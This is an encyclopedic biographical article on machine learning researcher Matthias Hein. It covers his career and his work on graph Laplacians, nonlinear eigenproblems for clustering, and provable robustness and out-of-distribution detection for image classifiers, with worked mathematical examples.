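# Matthias Hein: a career from graph-based learning to robust machine learning

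## Who is Matthias Hein, and what did his doctoral work establish?

Matthias Hein is a German computer scientist who holds the Bosch-endowed chair of machine learning at the University of Tübingen. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs derive their rules from examples rather than from a programmer. According to the university's page *Matthias Hein*, he coordinates its international master's programme in machine learning, belongs to the Tübingen AI Center, and aims to make machine learning systems robust, safe and explainable. Until about 2017 he worked mostly on the more abstract mathematics of graphs that researchers build from data. The bibliography dblp lists him as *Matthias Hein 0001* to distinguish him from two namesakes, one at the Technische Universität Ilmenau and one in the physics department at Wuppertal.

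| Date | Post or event |
|---|---|
| 1996–2002 | Studies physics at the University of Tübingen |
| 2002–2007 | Researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, Tübingen |
| 2005 | Doctorate from the Technische Universität (TU) Darmstadt |
| 2007–2018 | Professor at Saarland University, Saarbrücken |
| 2011 | German Pattern Recognition Award |
| 2012 | Starting Grant from the European Research Council |
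| 2018 | Appointment to the Bosch-endowed chair, Tübingen |
| 2019 | Tübingen announces the master's programme in machine learning |

Accounts differ on when he began in Saarbrücken. *Top researcher appointed Bosch-endowed chair*, a release from Cyber Valley, the research network around Tübingen and Stuttgart, dates his teaching there from 2011. A 2012 Saarland University release on the news service idw dates his professorship from 2007. The earlier date fits better, since his group's page, the University of Tübingen's *Prof. Dr. Matthias Hein*, lists a researcher who left in 2009.

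A few terms recur throughout his work. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of several classes. Many classifiers are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic steps using numbers adjusted during training on examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. An out-of-distribution input is different in kind from the data used to train the model. A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges, which can have weights representing the strength of each connection. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix does so.

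### From relativity to learning theory

Hein trained as a physicist. According to the CV in his doctoral thesis, *Geometrical Aspects of Statistical Learning Theory* (2005), he studied physics at Tübingen from October 1996 to February 2002, with mathematics as his minor subject. He wrote his diploma thesis under Jörg Frauendiener on the numerical simulation of axially symmetric, isolated systems in general relativity. Relativity treats gravity as curvature, and his doctoral thesis also uses the geometry of curved spaces, along with Einstein's shorthand for writing sums.

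In June 2002 Hein joined Bernhard Schölkopf's department at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, but his doctorate came from TU Darmstadt. He submitted the thesis on 30 September 2005 and defended it on 9 November, with Thomas Hofmann as first referee and Schölkopf as second. Bernt Schiele, with whom he later published on robustness, chaired the committee.

Olivier Bousquet and Ulrike von Luxburg, two of Hein's colleagues, shaped his doctoral work. In his acknowledgements, Hein thanked Bousquet for guiding him into learning theory through long discussions that ranged from pure mathematics to theoretical physics, and von Luxburg for the mutual support in what he called their small "theory" group. Both were also working on the problem covered in the longest chapter of his thesis.

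### From samples to a curved surface

That problem concerns data with many measured features but few degrees of freedom. In a series of photographs of a slowly turning object, for example, each photograph is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, perhaps a million of them. Only the angle changes, so the points lie along a curve. Hein assumed more generally that data lie on a submanifold, a smooth curved surface of low dimension *m* inside a space of much higher dimension. The researcher doesn't know the surface and has only *n* points drawn from it at random.

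A neighbourhood graph represents the surface. Each point is a node, and an edge joins any two points whose straight-line distance is below a chosen radius *h*. The relevant distance runs along the surface and is never shorter than the straight line, but it cannot be measured without knowing the surface. The two distances are nearly equal for points close together.

The graph Laplacian is a matrix that measures how much a function changes between connected nodes. Let W be the matrix whose entry w_ij is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j (zero if there is none), and let D be the diagonal matrix whose i-th entry d_i is the sum of row i of W. Then

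L = D − W, which means (Lf)(i) = Σ_j w_ij (f(i) − f(j)).

Suppose three nodes lie in a row, with an edge of weight 1 between neighbours, and f has the values 0, 1 and 3. The rows of L are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). Applying L gives 0 − 1 = −1 at the first node, (1 − 0) + (1 − 3) = −1 at the middle node and 3 − 1 = 2 at the last, so Lf = (−1, −1, 2). Multiplying f and Lf entry by entry and adding the results gives the smoothness score, 0 − 1 + 6 = 5. Adding the squared differences along the edges gives the same score, 1² + 2² = 5. A constant function has no differences along the edges, so its score is 0.

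If only the end nodes have known labels, 0 and 3, a middle value of 1.5 gives the lowest score, 4.5. Semi-supervised learning, which uses a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, can fill in the missing labels by choosing the values that give the lowest score.

On a smooth surface, the counterpart of L is the Laplace–Beltrami operator, which governs how heat spreads over the surface. Roughly, it compares a function's value at a point with the average over a tiny ball around the point. Most people in machine learning assumed that L, suitably scaled, approaches this operator as *n* grows and *h* shrinks, and they used this assumption to justify their algorithms, as Hein, Audibert and von Luxburg remarked in *From Graphs to Manifolds* at the 2005 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT). For points drawn at random, only fragments of a proof existed.

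This is difficult because two errors must vanish together. Averaging over a ball of radius *h* introduces a bias, which shrinks with *h*. Replacing that average with a sum over the sample points in the ball introduces random error, which grows as the ball contains fewer points. Mikhail Belkin and Stéphane Lafon had dealt only with the bias. Bousquet, Olivier Chapelle and Hein had let *n* grow first and then shrunk *h*, while von Luxburg, Belkin and Bousquet had kept *h* fixed. Hein and colleagues let both change at once, which is closer to practice because people use finer scales as they get more data. Belkin and Partha Niyogi independently proved a related special case for the same conference. The paper by Hein, von Luxburg and Jean-Yves Audibert won a Student Paper Award there, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems records in *Empirical Inference Award* (2005).

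### What happens when the samples are uneven

Real data is denser in some regions of the surface than in others. The fuller journal version, *Graph Laplacians and their Convergence on Random Neighborhood Graphs* (Hein, Audibert and von Luxburg, 2007), derives the limits of the three graph Laplacians then in common use. All three converge to the Laplace–Beltrami operator, up to a constant factor, when the data density *p* is constant, but their limits differ when *p* varies.

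Hein and his coauthors also allowed for a correction, proposed by Ronald Coifman and Lafon, that divides each edge weight by (d_i d_j)^λ. Setting λ = 0 leaves the weights unchanged, and λ = 1 reduces the influence of densely sampled regions. In the table, which omits constant factors, I is the identity matrix and Δ is the Laplace–Beltrami operator.

| Version | Formula | Limit for λ = 0 | Limit for λ = 1 |
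|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | I − D⁻¹W | −Δ₂f | −Δf |
| Unnormalized | D − W | −p Δ₂f | −(1/p) Δf |
| Normalized | I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2) | −√p Δ₂(f/√p) | −(1/√p) Δ(√p f) |

Here Δ₂f = Δf + (2/p)⟨∇p, ∇f⟩ is a weighted Laplace–Beltrami operator. Its extra term is large where the function and the density both change steeply in the same direction. Only the random walk version approaches an operator of this weighted family without a further factor. (The thesis and the 2005 paper use the name "normalized" for the random walk version.)

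The differences can be large even for simple functions. Hein and colleagues drew 2,500 points in the plane from a bell-shaped distribution around the origin and used the function f = x₁ + x₂ − 4, whose ordinary Laplacian is zero everywhere. With λ = 0, the random walk version approaches a multiple of x₁ + x₂, while the unnormalized version approaches the same expression times e^(−‖x‖²/2), which is close to zero a few units from the centre.

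The theorem concerns one smooth function at one point. The sample points must be independent draws from a smooth, positive density. The surface must have bounded curvature and must not come arbitrarily close to itself. It may have an edge, but the point in question must not lie on it. The radius must shrink slowly enough that n·h^(m+2)/log n goes to infinity. The normalized version needs the exponent m + 4, which the 2005 paper had required for the random walk version too. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the radius under the weaker condition takes 16 times as many points on a two-dimensional surface and about 4,000 times as many on a ten-dimensional one, so the theory is most useful when *m* is small.

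The result lets users decide by purpose, rather than habit, whether the density of the data should have an effect. Someone who scans a curved object with a laser wants only its shape, but the scanning procedure produces an uneven cloud of points. The random walk version with λ = 1 removes the density from the limit. Someone who spreads a few labels over many unlabelled points usually wants the density to count, on the assumption that the boundary between two classes runs through a sparse region. With λ = 0, the smoothness score approaches the integral of ‖∇f‖²p², so a change of label raises the score most where the data are dense.

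In the 2005 paper, Hein and colleagues argued against the unnormalized version, partly because its correct scaling depends on *m*, which the user seldom knows. With the wrong scaling, the estimate diverges or vanishes. The thesis, submitted later that year, and the 2007 article are milder. The extra factor *p* makes labels spread faster through dense regions, which can be useful in label propagation, and Hein and colleagues concluded that neither the unnormalized nor the random walk version was best for every purpose.

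The thesis also offers a way to estimate *m*. Hein took a weighted count of close pairs of points in subsamples of different sizes, shrinking the radius at a different rate for each candidate dimension. The scaled count settles at a finite value if the candidate is right, diverges if it is too high, and goes to zero if it is too low, so he picked the dimension for which the count changes least across subsample sizes.

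### Eigenvectors, and how fast they converge

Spectral clustering divides data into groups using the eigenvectors of a graph Laplacian, so it needs more than convergence at single points. The 2007 article left that case open. Hein returned to it while in Saarbrücken, with Moritz Gerlach, a member of his group until 2015, and two mathematicians in the United States, Nicolás García Trillos and Dejan Slepčev. In *Error estimates for spectral convergence of the graph Laplacian* (García Trillos et al., 2018; journal version 2020), they proved that both eigenvalues and eigenvectors converge, with an error of order (log n / n)^(1/(2m)).

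An earlier preprint by others had reached only the exponent 1/(4m + 14). On a three-dimensional surface, the new exponent is 1/6 and the old one is 1/26. Ignoring logarithms, halving the guaranteed error takes 64 times as much data at the new rate and about 67 million times as much at the old one. The radius may also shrink faster than the pointwise theorem allows, almost to the size at which the graph becomes disconnected.

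The theorem holds in a narrower setting, where the surface is bounded and has no edge, and the density stays above some positive minimum. Even there, when the radius is set to give this rate, only about the first √(n/log n) eigenvalues carry information about the surface. One of the arguments Hein and colleagues made in 2005 was that the limit of the unnormalized version has a continuous spectrum, which would leave clustering with no well-separated eigenvectors to converge to. García Trillos and colleagues showed instead that, in this narrower setting, the limit's eigenvalues are discrete and the graph's eigenvalues approach them.

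### Margins, kernels and the years to 2007

The other two parts of the thesis concern the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. It works only with distances that fit into a Hilbert space, an extension of ordinary Euclidean space, and it is hard to check whether a given distance does. Every metric space fits into a Banach space, which has lengths but not necessarily angles, so Hein formulated the widest-margin principle there. The exact problem is harder to solve in that setting, so he gave an approximate method, which becomes exact if the data are treated as a finite set of points. He also built kernels, or measures of similarity, for probability distributions such as the colour histograms of images. Some of these kernels account for the similarity between colours, so two histograms with no colour in common can still count as partly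 similar. In four experiments, the new kernels often did better than standard ones and otherwise about as well. He published the margin work with Bousquet and Schölkopf and the kernel work with Bousquet, both in 2005.

Hein made his name with his results on graphs. The German Association for Pattern Recognition (DAGM) gave him its 2011 award, and the citation in *German Pattern Recognition Award 2011* (2011) called him "one of the pioneers of a rigorous theoretical foundation of manifold learning". Prize citations are usually generous, but this one bases its praise on the convergence theorem and the link the theorem gives between diffusion on a surface and label propagation on a graph.

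He stayed in Schölkopf's department for about two years after his doctorate. The publication list of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems shows that he continued the same research programme. He wrote a COLT 2006 paper alone on the convergence of graph-based smoothness scores, worked with Markus Maier on removing noise from data near a submanifold, and wrote a paper with Maier and von Luxburg on finding clusters in nearest-neighbour graphs. In 2007 he left for Saarland University.

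## What did he do at Saarland University, and what did the ERC grant produce?

Hein worked at Saarland University in Saarbrücken from 2007 to 2018. His doctoral work had explained why existing graph methods behave as they do, and at Saarland he began to design new ones. Most of them use nonlinear eigenproblems, which generalise the search for a matrix's eigenvectors by replacing the matrix with a nonlinear operator. The European Research Council (ERC) funded five years of this research, which also led him to neural networks.

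### Posts and grants

Some accounts, including *Cyber Valley*, Bosch's 2018 release on his later chair, give 2011 as his starting date, which may reflect a promotion. DAGM described him as a "(tenured) professor" in 2011, so he may have held a junior or temporary professorship before then. This is a guess, since none of these sources gives his rank in 2007.

He was also a principal investigator in the Cluster of Excellence on Multimodal Computing and Interaction (MMCI). The German Research Foundation (DFG) set up this research network in 2007 and renewed it in 2012, according to the cluster's website. Its original members included the university's computer science and language science departments. In Saarland Informatics Campus' *New teaching concept*, Hein proposed opening machine learning courses to students of other subjects and to company employees. He thought people often overlooked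 how much work a learning problem requires before anyone chooses a method.

Two grants supported the work on nonlinear eigenproblems. The first, described in DFG's *Nonlinear eigenproblems for high-dimensional data analysis*, ran from 2011 to 2016 as part of a national priority programme in mathematics, with Simon Setzer as a participant. The second was an ERC Starting Grant, a European award that helps early-career researchers build their own line of work. It paid 1.27 million euros for the project NOLEPRO (Nonlinear Eigenproblems for Data Analysis) from October 2012 to September 2017. The idw release gives a success rate of 12 percent, but that figure covers the 4,080 applicants of 2011, the year before Hein's award.

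Mathematicians had studied nonlinear eigenproblems for decades, but data analysts hardly used them. In his DFG proposal, Hein blamed this on a lack of algorithms. He expected that nonlinear eigenvectors, unlike linear ones, could be made sparse (with mostly zero entries) and resistant to outliers in the data.

### Splitting a graph in two

Clustering shows what the nonlinear version adds. Suppose someone wants to divide a graph into two groups of nodes, cutting few edges but keeping both groups reasonably large. One measure of success is the ratio Cheeger cut,

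RCC(C) = cut(C) / min(|C|, |C̄|),

where C is one group, C̄ is the other, |C| is the number of nodes in C, and cut(C) is the total weight of the edges between the groups. Lower is better.

If two triangles are joined by one edge and all weights equal 1, separating the triangles cuts one edge and leaves three nodes on each side, so the ratio is 1/3. The denominator discourages trivial splits. If a seventh node were attached to one triangle by a single edge, separating it would also cut only one edge, but the ratio would be 1.

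Finding the split with the lowest ratio is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every graph. Standard spectral clustering replaces the problem with an easier one. It gives each node i a number f_i and minimises

Σ w_ij (f_i − f_j)² / Σ f_i²

over all nonzero vectors f whose entries add up to zero, where the upper sum runs over the edges. The solution is the second eigenvector of the graph Laplacian, which standard software finds quickly. A threshold then turns the numbers into two groups.

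For the two triangles, the solution is roughly (1, 1, 0.56) on one and (−0.56, −1, −1) on the other, and its value is 0.44. The actual split, written as 1 on one triangle and −1 on the other, has a higher value of 0.67, so the minimizing vector does not describe a split. Squaring penalizes one large jump more than several small ones, so the solution spreads the change over several edges. Thresholding at zero still recovers the right split here, but on larger graphs it can produce a split much worse than the best one.

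Hein and Bühler (2010), in *An Inverse Power Method for Nonlinear Eigenproblems with Applications in 1-Spectral Clustering*, used absolute values instead of squares:

F₁(f) = Σ w_ij |f_i − f_j| / Σ |f_i|,

over vectors that are not constant and have median zero. With f equal to 1 on one triangle and 0 on the other, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 3, so F₁ is 1/3, the same as the ratio Cheeger cut. This agreement holds for any split of any graph, provided that the 1s are on the smaller side.

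Vectors with more than two values cannot do better. Let f be 0 on one triangle and (2, 2, 1) on the other, with the 1 at the node where the joining edge starts. Then F₁ = 3/5. Thresholding f at 0 selects the whole second triangle, with a ratio of 1/3, and thresholding at 1 selects two nodes, with a ratio of 2/2. Adding the numerators and adding the denominators gives (1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 3/5. A fraction formed this way always lies between the original two, so at least one threshold gives a split no worse than f. The general proof uses the same idea.

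The graph 1-Laplacian is the nonlinear operator associated with F₁. On a connected graph, its second eigenvalue equals the minimum ratio Cheeger cut. Researchers call this eigenvalue problem an exact, or tight, relaxation of the cut problem.

In 2009, Hein and his doctoral student Thomas Bühler had approached this case gradually, using differences raised to a power p between 1 and 2. If h is the best ratio divided by the largest node degree, choosing the best threshold for the second eigenvector guarantees a value of at most p·h^(1/p). For h = 0.01, this bound is 0.2 for the linear method (p = 2) but about 0.017 for p = 1.1. The cuts improved, but computing them took longer.

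### The inverse power method

The ordinary inverse power method finds the eigenvector of a matrix A with the smallest eigenvalue by repeatedly solving A·f_new = f_old. Hein and Bühler extended it to ratios R(f)/S(f) of convex functions. In clustering, R is the numerator of F₁ and S is the denominator. Each round works as follows:

1. Compute the current ratio λ = R(f)/S(f).
2. Replace S by its linear approximation ⟨s, u⟩, where s is a slope of S at the current vector f.
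3. Find the vector u, of length at most 1, that minimises R(u) − λ⟨s, u⟩.
4. Subtract the median of u from all its entries and use the result as the new f.

The third step is a convex problem, which has no false minima, and it need not be solved precisely in the early rounds. The expression there is zero at u = f, so its minimum is zero or negative. If the minimum is negative, then R(u) < λ⟨s, u⟩, and since ⟨s, u⟩ is never larger than S(u), the new ratio is below λ. If it is zero, the algorithm has reached an eigenvector and stops. (Hein and Bühler chose s so that subtracting the median does not disturb this argument.)

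They tested the method on "two moons", an artificial set of 2,000 points in two interlocking crescents, and on two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST (70,000 images) and USPS (9,298 images). In the table, "cut" is the ratio Cheeger cut for two moons and a ten-group measure for the digits, and "error" is the share of points in the wrong group.

| Data | Linear: cut, error | p = 1.1: cut, error | Inverse power: cut, error |
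|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons (average of 100 draws) | 0.0247, 16.9% | 0.0196, 5.8% | 0.0195, 4.6% |
| MNIST | 0.2252, 18.8% | 0.1529, 12.9% | 0.1507, 12.4% |
| USPS | 0.8180, 16.9% | 0.6676, 13.1% | 0.6661, 13.5% |

The 2009 method had already achieved most of the improvement in the cuts. The new method was much faster and had a proof of convergence, which a similarly fast rival by Arthur Szlam and Xavier Bresson lacked. The USPS row shows that a lower cut does not always mean fewer errors, because the cut only approximates the grouping people want.

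The reformulation is exact, but it is not convex, so the difficulty of the original problem remains. The algorithm may stop at an eigenvector that does not give the best split. Hein and Bühler therefore recommended several random starts and used the best of 101 runs for the digits. They proved that, for splits into two groups, a run that starts from the linear method's split never ends with a worse one. In its 2011 citation, DAGM described the cuts as "guaranteed to outperform" standard spectral clustering. This is slightly too strong because the theorem allows a tie.

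The gains also depended on the application. Hein and Bühler applied the method to sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a few features that together explain much of the variation in a dataset. On three gene-expression datasets, its results matched those of two recent competing methods so closely that the curves coincided.

### What the ERC project reported

The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes a large class of combinatorial problems with exact relaxations into nonlinear eigenproblems. It reports better solutions than other relaxations produce, "often by large margin". The 2010 experiments support this claim for linear eigenvectors, with cuts 19 to 33 percent lower, but the differences from other nonlinear methods were under 3 percent. Those experiments also predate the grant, and Hein used the earlier results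 as the starting point for his proposal.

The project extended the approach to other problems. dblp lists papers from the grant period on choosing teams in social networks (2013), on hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two nodes (2013), on splitting a graph into any number of balanced groups (2014) and on networks with both friendly and hostile links (2016). The coauthors included Syama Sundar Rangapuram, Pedro Mercado and Francesco Tudisco, all members of Hein's group.

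Another result concerns problems that an algorithm can solve completely. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a matrix with only positive entries has exactly one positive eigenvector, apart from scaling, and it belongs to the largest eigenvalue. Repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by the matrix finds this eigenvector. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the starting vector (1, 0) becomes (2, 1), then (5, 4), then (14, 13), and its direction approaches that of the eigenvector (1, 1).

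Hein, Tudisco and Antoine Gautier, a doctoral student in the group, extended this theory to tensors, arrays of numbers with more than two indices. They studied maps in which raising an input never lowers an output, and in which scaling one block of inputs by a factor scales each block of outputs by a fixed power of that factor. Finding the largest nonlinear eigenvector is NP-hard in general, but according to CORDIS, the project considerably enlarged the class of nonnegative tensor problems for which this can be done efficiently. The main papers appeared in 2019, after the grant ended, and a longer treatment followed in *SIAM Review* in 2023.

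### From eigenvectors to neural networks

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures its errors on the training examples. The usual methods follow the slope of the loss downhill, and they can stop in a valley that is not the lowest. Gautier, Nguyen and Hein (2016), in *Globally Optimal Training of Generalized Polynomial Neural Networks with Nonlinear Spectral Methods*, used Perron–Frobenius theory to rule this out for a special class of networks. With one hidden layer, the score for class r is

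f_r(x) = Σ_l w_rl (Σ_m u_lm x_m)^(α_l).

The inputs x and the weights w and u must not be negative, and the exponents α_l must be at least 1. The weights must also have a fixed p-norm (the p-th root of the sum of their p-th powers).

Each training round computes the gradient, raises its entries to the power 1/(p − 1) and rescales the result to the fixed size. Gautier and colleagues built a small matrix from the network's dimensions and scales, with K + 1 rows for K classes. If the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1, every round brings any two sets of weights closer together by at least a constant factor, with distances measured on the logarithms of the weights. Training then leads to the global optimum from any starting point. Users can check the condition before training and have no learning rate to tune.

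The guarantee applies only to a modified objective, which rewards large total outputs as well as a low loss, because the proof requires every entry of the gradient to be positive. The hidden units must also have different exponents. Swapping two interchangeable units would produce a second optimum unless the units were identical, and the theorem allows only one optimum.

A large enough p always satisfies the condition, but it also makes the weights more alike. For two classes, two hidden units and all scales set to 1, the paper's simple recipe requires p above 27 for the output weights. At p = 28, a gradient entry 1,000 times as large as another produces a weight only 1.29 times as large. Gautier and colleagues considered their bounds stricter than necessary and reported competitive accuracy on a few small standard datasets, but the method is more useful as evidence that global training is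 possible in principle than as a replacement for ordinary training.

Hein and Quynh Nguyen, another of his doctoral students, next studied networks closer to those in common use. *The loss surface of deep and wide neural networks* (2017), which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), shows that almost every local minimum of the loss is global when the network has one very wide layer. That layer must have more units than there are training examples, and no later layer can be wider than the one before it. The theorem also assumes a fully connected network, a squared-error loss and smooth activation functions, which are the nonlinear steps between layers.

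For a fully connected network with 60,000 training images, that means a layer of more than 60,000 units, far more than most such networks have. Nguyen and Hein pointed out that the convolutional networks common in computer vision often have a layer this wide. The theorem describes the minima but does not prove that a training method will reach one, and a network that fits the training examples perfectly may still do poorly on new ones. The two extended the analysis to convolutional networks in 2018. By then Hein had also published his first guarantee on robustness to adversarial examples.

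### Work with Bernt Schiele

Bernt Schiele, who had chaired Hein's doctoral committee in Darmstadt, became a director at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken. Hein, Schiele and Joachim Weickert edited the proceedings of the 2013 German Conference on Pattern Recognition, held in Saarbrücken. dblp lists 17 joint journal and conference papers by Hein and Schiele from 2014 to 2023.

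The early ones combined Hein's mathematics with Schiele's field, computer vision. Anna Khoreva and Maksim Lapin both wrote master's theses with Hein before starting doctorates at Schiele's institute, according to the University of Tübingen group page. Khoreva worked with both on dividing videos into regions by spectral clustering, and later on training image-segmentation systems with rough labels instead of exact outlines. Lapin studied top-k error, which counts a mistake only if the correct class is missing from a classifier's k best guesses. This is a fairer measure when a photograph could reasonably have several labels.

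The collaboration continued after Hein returned to Tübingen. He and Schiele supervised David Stutz, whose thesis on robustness and uncertainty in deep learning won a dissertation award from DAGM.

### Prizes

Hein's University of Tübingen page lists the German Pattern Recognition Award and best-paper awards at three conferences. According to DAGM's *German Pattern Recognition Award*, he was the first to receive the prize under that name, in 2011, after it replaced the Olympus Award. The prize is meant for researchers no older than 35, and the association cited his work on manifolds and nonlinear eigenproblems.

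The COLT award was the 2005 student prize for the paper on graph Laplacians. The NeurIPS (then NIPS) prize was the 2008 Outstanding Student Paper Award. According to DAGM's citation, the winning paper showed that different neighbourhood graphs built from the same data can lead to different results in spectral clustering. This matches *Influence of graph construction on graph-based clustering measures*, by Markus Maier, Ulrike von Luxburg and Hein, which appeared at the conference that year.

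The university doesn't give the year or the paper's title for the award at Algorithmic Learning Theory (ALT). Hein's only ALT paper in dblp is the 2007 one on nearest-neighbour graphs, so that paper probably won the award.

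## How did he turn to robustness, and what did that work find?

Hein's first paper on adversarial examples dates from May 2017, when he was still in Saarbrücken and the ERC project had a few months left. In his work on loss surfaces, he had studied how well a network can fit its training examples. He now turned to whether a trained network gives the same answer when someone slightly changes the input. Often it does not, and researchers were breaking new defences almost as fast as others proposed them. Since then he has worked on proofs of robustness, the overconfidence of neural networks, and tests of whether a defence works.

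### A guaranteed distance

An attack can show that a classifier is fragile, but a failed attack does not prove that it is robust, because a better one might succeed. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017), Hein and Andriushchenko calculated a distance within which no change to an input can alter the classifier's decision. They presented this as the first such guarantee for individual inputs.

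A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Let c be the winning class for an input x, and j any other class. The gradient ∇f of a score lists how fast the score changes with each input number. The answer stays the same for every change δ whose length satisfies

‖δ‖ ≤ min { min_j [f_c(x) − f_j(x)] / max_y ‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖ , R },

where y ranges over all points within distance R of x. The fraction divides the winner's lead by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink nearby. If the lead is 2 and it can shrink by at most 4 per unit of distance, an attacker must move the input by at least 0.5. If it can shrink by at most 1 per unit, the fraction is 2, but with R = 1 the guarantee stops at 1 because the slopes farther out are unknown. A larger R raises this cap but may take in steeper places, so the algorithm searches for the best compromise.

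Earlier proposals had based their guarantees on the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. A good classifier is nearly flat within each class and steep at the borders, so that approach underestimates its robustness. In experiments on networks with one hidden layer, using only the slope near each input gave guarantees up to about eight times as large.

Hein and Andriushchenko also trained networks with a penalty on the gradient differences. On the MNIST digits, the penalty improved both the guarantees and the resistance to actual attacks, with similar or better accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the guarantees were not significantly better.

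The certified changes were small. For one image of a handwritten 1, an attack of length 1.1 changed the answer of a conventionally trained network, and an attack of length 2.6 changed the answer of a network trained with the penalty. No guarantee can exceed the length of a successful attack, so these lengths are upper limits on what could be certified for that image. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of length 1, and a change of length 1.1 spread evenly over the image's 784 pixels alters each by about 4 percent of its range.

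The calculation also becomes much harder with each added layer. On a 32-layer network, the penalty meant attackers had to make changes two to three times as large, but it slowed training tenfold and provided no guarantee. Hein and Andriushchenko called tight guarantees for deep networks a major open problem.

The group has kept working on proofs of robustness. Its papers listed on dblp cover decision trees (2019), changes measured in several ways at once (2020), and adversarial patches, which alter one area of an image (2023). Another 2023 paper deals with computer rounding errors, which can undermine a proof that assumes exact arithmetic.

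### Confidence far from the data

A classifier should be unsure about an input unlike anything it was trained on. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, the most common kind, do the opposite. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

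Because this step is linear on each side of zero, a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and each score is linear within a region. The regions are convex, so a straight line outwards from the origin cannot leave one and later return to it. After finitely many crossings, the line stays in one region. Beyond that point, every score changes at a constant rate along the line, and the gap between the top score and the others grows without limit, unless two classes share exactly the same rate.

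The network converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function. With two classes and a gap g between their scores, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−g)). If the gap is 0.5a at distance a, then at a = 2 the gap is 1 and the confidence is 73 percent. At a = 10 the gap is 5 and the confidence is 99.3 percent, even though there is no more evidence at this point than at the first.

A common correction is to divide all scores by a constant, but dividing by ten, for example, only makes the same confidence appear ten times farther out. Hein and colleagues concluded that only changing the architecture could remove the problem.

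Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, but the effect still appears in practice. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by growing factors, and a network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 99.9 percent confidence at a median factor of 8.1. After they moved the pixel values back into the valid range, the network's confidence was still above 95 percent on 99.9 percent of the images.

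Their remedy, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), fills half of each training batch with noise. For each noise image, the algorithm searches similar images for the one that makes the network most confident, and training lowers the network's confidence on that image. A simpler variant uses the noise images as they are. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, where 10 percent is the lowest possible value.

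| Images | Ordinary training | Plain noise added | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (similar photographs, other classes) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

ACET did not reduce accuracy. Its test error was 8.4 percent, compared with 8.9 percent under ordinary training. But it made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose images look much like the training data. The theorem also still applied, and the noise reached 99.9 percent confidence when scaled by a median factor of 45.3.

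Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, therefore changed the model itself. They added two estimates of how common an input is, one fitted to the training images (p_in) and one to a huge collection of miscellaneous images (p_out). With M classes and the network's own confidence s_y(x) in class y, the new confidence is

p(y|x) = [p_in(x) · s_y(x) + p_out(x)/M] / [p_in(x) + p_out(x)].

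This is a weighted average of the network's prediction and an equal probability for every class, so it never changes which class ranks highest. For example, if the network is certain of one class out of ten and p_out is 99 times p_in, the confidence is (1 + 9.9)/100, or 10.9 percent. Both density estimates are sums of bell curves, but those in p_out are wider, so p_out decreases more slowly and is much larger than p_in far from the data. For any ε above zero, the theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which the confidence is at most (1 + ε)/M.

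The model also gives an upper limit on its confidence throughout a neighbourhood of an input. Meinke and Hein chose neighbourhoods of noise images where this limit was below 1.1/M, and searched them for inputs that would fool other detection methods. Every other method failed on at least one dataset.

### Unfamiliar images that were not unfamiliar

These guarantees are strongest far from the training data, and unfamiliar images that resemble that data are harder to detect. Much of the research on detecting such images uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers show a detector images from other collections and count how many it rejects.

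Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the usual test sets. They found objects from ImageNet classes in 59.5 percent of the images from Places and 57.0 percent of those from Species. Only two sets were below 5 percent. Sometimes the categories overlapped, as with "hayfield" and ImageNet's "hay", and sometimes the object was in the background.

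Such errors penalise better models. In a picture of a flying fox with oranges behind it, a strong classifier recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, but its high confidence counted as a mistake. A weaker classifier wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey", but its low confidence counted as correct. On Species, more than 85 percent of one strong detector's supposed errors were images that contained an ImageNet object.

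Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. Other researchers have used it, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls it a reliable benchmark because of this manual inspection.

Tests on NINCO also showed that one of the best detectors, based on the Mahalanobis distance, worked very well with some networks and poorly with others of similar accuracy. The detector uses an image's features, the numbers a network computes just before the final scores. It averages the features of each class and measures how far a new image's features lie from the nearest average, allowing for how widely the data spread in each direction. It assumes that every class has the same bell-shaped spread.

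Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, showed that many networks violate this assumption because the lengths of their feature vectors vary too much. Images with short feature vectors, including plain black images, passed as familiar regardless of content. The fix, which requires no retraining, is to divide every feature vector by its length first, so that (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8).

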